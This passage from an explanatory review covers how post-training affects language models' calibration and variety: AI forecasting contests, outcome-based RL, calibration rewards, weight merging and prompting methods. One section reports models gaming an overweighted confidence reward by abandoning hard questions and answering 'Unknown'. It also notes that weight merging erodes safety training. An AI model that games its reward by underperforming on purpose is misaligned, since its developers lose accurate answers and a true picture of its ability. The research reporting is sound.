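The summer difference is far too small to separate from chance (p = 0.935). With a gap of 0.26, that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals to a lead of about 6 for the bots. That rules out a gap like the one in 2025, but a modest one is still possible. On the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

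The result also depended heavily on which bots were chosen. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the tie describes only the best bots.

AI systems have also done well in other forecasting contests. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. He had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, and now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters. AI systems took the top two places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and AFP reported in October that no AI had won it before.

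Stories of trading profits are weaker evidence, because people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it at conferences. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim, which Alexander believes, that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi.

These forecasting systems are built on tuned models, and the best of them forecast about as well as professionals do, so it is hard to maintain that tuning ruins a model's ability to judge what is likely to happen. But Alexander describes the usual system as a commercial model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process with various prompts and tools. The system might therefore forecast well because it searches thoroughly and averages many attempts, even if the model's own probabilities are poor.

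### Training on real outcomes

Developers can also tune a model on the outcomes themselves. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had built from Qwen 2.5. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events, and gave the model each question with news headlines from before a chosen date. The model reasoned and stated a probability p, and its reward was

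−(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so the reward favours honest probabilities, unlike the right-or-wrong rewards of ordinary RLVR. The model saw each question only once and in order of date, because on a second pass it would have started to memorise what had happened.

The researchers tested the results on 1,265 questions, all with prediction dates after the last training question had been settled. They used another model to find and remove questions whose headlines gave away the answer.

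| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the starting model's score and the market's, and the small trained model scored better than o1, one of the strongest models available when the study began. In a simulation where each model bet one share on every question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. The simulation added a cent to each price for costs and assumed the bets wouldn't change market prices.

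Not all of the improvement came from the 10,000 real questions. The best model also trained on 100,000 software-generated questions. Its score combines seven forecasts, while the starting model's comes from one. A single forecast from a model trained only on the real questions scored 0.199. The scoring also gave 0.25 to any answer without a readable probability, so a model could improve its score a little by learning the format.

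The choice of update rule mattered as much as the reward. With standard GRPO and no further safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. GRPO compares a group of attempts and divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues attribute the extreme forecasts to this division.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 10% and 0%. If the event doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.01 and 0, so the 0% forecast scores slightly higher. If it does happen, they are −0.81 and −1, so the 0% forecast scores much lower. On average the 10% forecast does better, with −0.09 against −0.10. After the division, however, the forecast with the higher reward always gets +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. The 0% forecast gets +1 nine times in ten, so its average advantage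 is +0.8, and training pushes the model towards 0%. When the researchers left out the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges, though the model began to produce some gibberish and to mix Chinese with English.

So a proper scoring rule isn't enough to make a model report its uncertainty accurately if the training algorithm discards the size of the model's mistakes. Ordinary RLVR runs that use the same division may have a related problem, although their rewards are only 0 or 1, so there is less information about size to lose.

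Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, repeated the idea with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and left out the division from the start. They used log loss for the reward and 5,120 questions that software had generated from news articles. On 293 Metaculus questions written by people, the results were:

| Model | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
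| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Combining forecasts barely helped here, so the gain must have come from the training. The starting model was a very poor forecaster. Always saying 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. The model's Brier score was hardly better than that, and its average log loss was worse, at 0.721.

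Much of the gain came from better calibration. Miscalibration adds at least roughly the square of the ECE to a Brier score, and this square fell from 0.047 to 0.011. If the actual amounts were close to these minimums, better calibration would account for about half of the total improvement of 0.068, and the rest would come from better distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The ordinary Qwen model had evidently kept, or could quickly learn, a better sense of what was likely than its stated probabilities suggested. Probes of other forecasting models' internal activity also support this.

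### The missing base model

None of these forecasting studies includes a model that has only been through pretraining. DeepSeek had already tuned the "base" model in the 2025 study on 800,000 examples. The "pretrained baseline" in *Future-as-Label* reasons before it answers, so it has been through post-training too. The studies therefore show that one kind of tuning can improve on another, but not whether the first round of tuning made the models worse forecasters than they were after pretraining. Outsiders can't test this for Qwen3-32B because its base version isn't public.

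Researchers could run the comparison on a model such as Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They could give every copy the same headlines and the same yes-or-no question, read off the probability of "yes", and calculate the Brier score. The base model would need worked examples in its prompt. It has never learned to use long reasoning or web searches, so a test that allowed them would put it at a disadvantage and would measure which model is more useful. Forbidding them would come closer to measuring which model gives better probabilities.

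The questions would also have to be about events that happened after both the pretraining data and the tuning data end. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that a test can give away the outcome either through later information in the prompt or through the model's training data. Leaks through training could favour the tuned model, because developers often collect tuning data months after the pretraining data ends.

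Without such a test, we can only guess from the evidence on other tasks. Base models gave better probabilities than instruction-tuned ones on exam questions and survey answers, so a base model might well beat its tuned version if neither can reason first. If both can reason and do research, the tuned model would very probably do better.

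## Can the losses be prevented or reversed?

If base models give better probabilities and tuned models are more useful, developers would like one system with both advantages. Some researchers change the training rewards so that they no longer favor overconfidence. Others combine a tuned model with its base version, or look for prompts that bring out variety the tuned model rarely shows. These remedies can also help show whether tuning destroys information or hides it. If a new prompt alone restores what was missing, the tuned model must still have contained it, but a remedy that needs the base model doesn't settle the question.

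### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a term for confidence to the usual RLVR reward. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score with its sign reversed. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

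Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² otherwise, so the average is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the score otherwise, so the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the average score is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.20 for stating 100%. When q equals p, the average score is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

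The researchers trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which often left the answer uncertain. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
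|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RLVR with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one point. But it taught the model a new skill rather than preserving one the base model had. The calibration error here is for stated confidence, which base models are bad at, and this one was even worse at it on HotpotQA than the model after ordinary RLVR.

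The skill carried over only partly to the other tests, where an ECE of 0.21 is still high. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%. Its HotpotQA outputs were longer, at 249 tokens on average instead of 92, because it wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, it used only 113 tokens and had an ECE of 0.09. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

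A second experiment, on mathematics, began with a short round of supervised tuning on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis. The tuning improved the model's ECE on mathematics from 0.10 to 0.08 but lowered its accuracy on unrelated tests from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The ordinary RLVR model retained some information about its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, the probabilities of its answer tokens were far too high, but they separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.72 versus 0.69). On mathematics, they did little better than chance (0.52 versus 0.67 for RLCR's stated confidence).

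### Rewards that favour wrong answers

If the Brier term has too much weight relative to the correctness term, a model can score better by not trying to answer hard questions. Suppose the Brier term has a weight of k. A model that has probability p of being right, and reports it accurately, scores p − k·p(1 − p) on average. With k = 2, this is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right then loses 0.12 on average by trying, but scores zero if it writes "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. With the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score on every question.

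*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models do learn this trick. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct after training on a version of HotpotQA with some sources removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
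| Correctness and doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model gave up mostly on the harder questions, as the calculation predicts. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalties have no upper limit, and adding it to the correctness reward makes giving up the better policy whenever p is below about 0.65. The problem doesn't always appear. The doubled Brier term reduced accuracy to zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed it on another.

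Many rewards avoid the trick. Tan and colleagues showed that these rewards are closely related to the marking scheme of Kalai and colleagues, which deducts t/(1 − t) points for a mistake at a confidence threshold of t. Averaging that scheme over all thresholds gives a reward for stated confidence. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds count more, gives exactly RLCR. With equal weights, a right answer with confidence c earns c and a wrong one earns c + log(1 − c).

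The equal-weight version penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, claiming 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13, while claiming 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, either claim lowers it by 0.04. Other versions penalise underconfidence more. The researchers trained models with eight rewards that varied in this balance. As the penalty for overconfidence grew relative to the penalty for underconfidence, the models' errors mostly shifted from overconfidence towards underconfidence, as expected. The exception was a model that often failed to produce its answers in the required format.

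A developer could use this to make a medical assistant more cautious, for example. But a reward that in theory doesn't favour wrong answers can still disrupt training. The equal-weight version lowered accuracy on easy problems in one mathematics set from 53.1% to 33.1%. The models in the study had 2 to 4 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether larger ones would be disrupted as easily.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

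Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward is a mistake. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its confident answers are right more often than its doubtful ones. Making right answers more likely then also makes confident answers more likely, which raises average confidence. Better calibration requires lowering that average, so the two goals conflict.

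This is consistent with the proof for RLCR, which covers the best possible model, where accuracy and calibration are compatible. The conflict arises in the training steps taken to reach that model.

The DCPO method has the model finish its reasoning and answer before it states its confidence. A correctness reward then applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a calibration reward applies only to the confidence tokens. The target confidence combines whether this particular answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem.

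The researchers tested it on Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been through post-training. When the model also had to state its confidence, ordinary GRPO averaged 57.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.372 over five mathematics tests. RLCR averaged 56.5% and 0.139, and DCPO 60.8% and 0.128. DCPO's main advantage over RLCR was in accuracy, and most of it came from the hardest tests. Both methods scored 90.2% on MATH-500, an easier set. On the 2024 AIME, DCPO scored 41.6% and RLCR 32.8%, but a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is less than three problems. RLCR also did worse than GRPO on two sets of hard programming problems, so it probably loses some accuracy, though how much is uncertain.

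DCPO's calibration reward also has a theoretical weakness. It penalises the absolute distance from the target, which Tan and colleagues point out isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a problem and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one, and the model does best by always claiming 85% confidence. Using only the average accuracy of the eight attempts as the target would remove this incentive, but that version had a worse ECE in the experiment (0.209).

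### Averaging the weights with the base model

A developer who has both the base and the tuned model can repair calibration without any training. Each model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and the two sets match one to one, so a program can mix them:

merged weight = (1 − λ) · base weight + λ · tuned weight

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this for Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They mostly used a variant that interpolates along a curve instead of a straight line, but the simple average gave similar results. The table shows accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. It also shows scores for following instructions and for the hardest problems in a mathematics set.

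| Model | λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 (base) | 49.4% | 0.037 | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| | 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.219 | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| | 0.9 | 49.8% | 0.341 | 77.6% | 63.1% |
| | 1 (tuned) | 47.8% | 0.478 | 80.6% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 (base) | 32.7% | 0.059 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| | 0.5 | 36.5% | 0.049 | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| | 0.9 | 37.7% | 0.064 | 39.2% | 15.3% |
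| | 1 (tuned) | 37.7% | 0.191 | 73.0% | 19.9% |

The even mix of the Gemma models beat the tuned version by four percentage points on MMLU-Pro, with less than half the ECE, and was also more accurate than the base version. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen showed the same pattern, though Qwen's accuracy gains were smaller. Adjusting the temperature couldn't raise accuracy like this. On SimBench, which tests predictions of people's answers, the best mix scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned one.

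Mixing also lowered the scores for following instructions, shown in the last two columns. The even Gemma mix lost more than a third of the tuned model's score. With λ = 0.9, Gemma kept nearly all of that score and still improved on MMLU-Pro, but Llama lost almost half of its score. There may be no mix that suits every model, so a developer would have to test several.

Mixing also weakens safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of whether models avoid toxic text, the tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 86.4 and its base version 43.2. Restoring a tenth of the base weights lowered the score to 58.2, erasing most of the gain from tuning. Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their results don't quite support this, because every Qwen mix scored one to three points below its base model.

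The researchers suggest that tuning pushes a model into a narrow region of weights that makes it overconfident, and that averaging its weights with the base model's moves it back towards a broader region. They have no formal theory of why the merged model can outperform both the base and tuned models. Because the merged model is partly made from the base weights, we can't tell from it whether the tuned model had kept the base model's calibration.

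### Switching between the two models

Another approach leaves the base and tuned models unchanged and switches between them while generating text. Wang and colleagues, who had compared the variety of outputs from Llama 3 8B and its tuned version, developed a method called BACo (base-aligned collaboration). It uses a simple rule to choose which model supplies each word.

The best rule first checks the tuned model's most likely next token. If that token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it, which keeps the answer orderly. Otherwise, the rule checks the probability of the base model's most likely token. If that probability is below a threshold, many continuations are plausible, and the base model chooses the next token. If not, the tuned model chooses it. Raising the threshold lets the base model write more of the text, which increases variety.

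The researchers plotted how much variety each method achieved at each level of quality, using 11 measures of variety and two of quality, and compared the areas under the curves. The best versions of BACo averaged 0.403 across three sets of open-ended tasks, compared with 0.186 for the tuned model at various temperatures and 0.261 for an earlier method that also combines two models.

Including the base model mattered more than the rule for switching between models. On one of the three sets, the best rule scored 0.474 and random switching scored 0.451, although random switching did worse on measures of meaning. When the researchers replaced the base model with a second tuned model, the score fell to 0.014.

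Human judges preferred BACo's answers to the tuned model's for variety on 79% of the prompts in one set and 64% in another, and also rated BACo's answers higher for quality. But the comparison may favor BACo. A reward model gave the tuned model's answers an average of 5.93, well below the 7.62 its ordinary answers received in the researchers' first trial, so the tuned model was probably running at a high temperature. If so, the result shows that switching is a better way to get variety than raising the temperature, but not that BACo's answers are as good as the tuned model's usual ones.

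BACo requires access to both models, and at high thresholds it tends to end answers too early because either model can produce the token that ends the text. Most tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one check with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, 15% of BACo's outputs fell in the most varied range, compared with 8% for the better of two ordinary sampling methods at the same quality.

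### Asking the tuned model for several answers

Users of closed models can't do any of this, but they can change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues based one such method, verbalised sampling, on their theory of typicality bias. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a particular joke when the user asks for one joke but a varied set when the user asks for a distribution.

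Models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet generated 30 outputs for each prompt, five at a time. The table gives average variety on a scale where 0 means all the outputs have the same embedding.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Variety rose to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its original level, but asking only for a list accounted for 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. In human ratings, the probabilities also added little for jokes, but for stories nearly all the improvement came with the probabilities.

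*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalised sampling does about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities after a plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalised-sampling prompt. Asking for probabilities doesn't explain most of this gap, because a matching prompt without them reached only 76.3%. Adding probabilities to the plain request lowered GPT-4o's coverage to 87.2% but slightly raised that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Asking for several answers clearly helps, but the benefit of also asking for their probabilities is less clear.

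Verbalised sampling has other limits. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, especially with smaller models, and larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Users can adjust the effect, however, by asking for answers with a probability below a chosen threshold, such as 1%, which gives more unusual results.

For random choices, Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* prompts the model to write a random string of characters and then work out its choice from the string. To pick one of seven hiding places, for instance, the model could convert the characters to numbers, add them up and take the remainder after dividing by seven. Sakana AI reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 came close to true random sampling this way. The string only has to be hard to predict, so the method can work even if the model's direct choices are still heavily biased.

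These prompts use only the tuned model, so whatever they bring out was still in the model. Raising the temperature on multiple-choice questions and presenting a model's answer as the user's also use only the tuned model, and both reduced overconfidence. Further training is weaker evidence that the information remained, because training can add information as well as uncover it. Still, spectrum tuning worked almost as well from an instruction-tuned model as from a base model, and supervised tuning on a model's own solutions corrected its confidence after reinforcement learning.

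Zhang and colleagues estimate that verbalised sampling recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Some of the rest may have been error not worth recovering, and a better prompt might recover more. But *PRISM* (2026) points out that post-training data, the learned weights and the way a program samples from the model can all reduce variety, so a prompt may not be able to undo all of the loss. BACo's results fit that view, since it used the base model to do better than several prompting methods. However, those tests used mostly small models, and prompts for variety work best on large ones.
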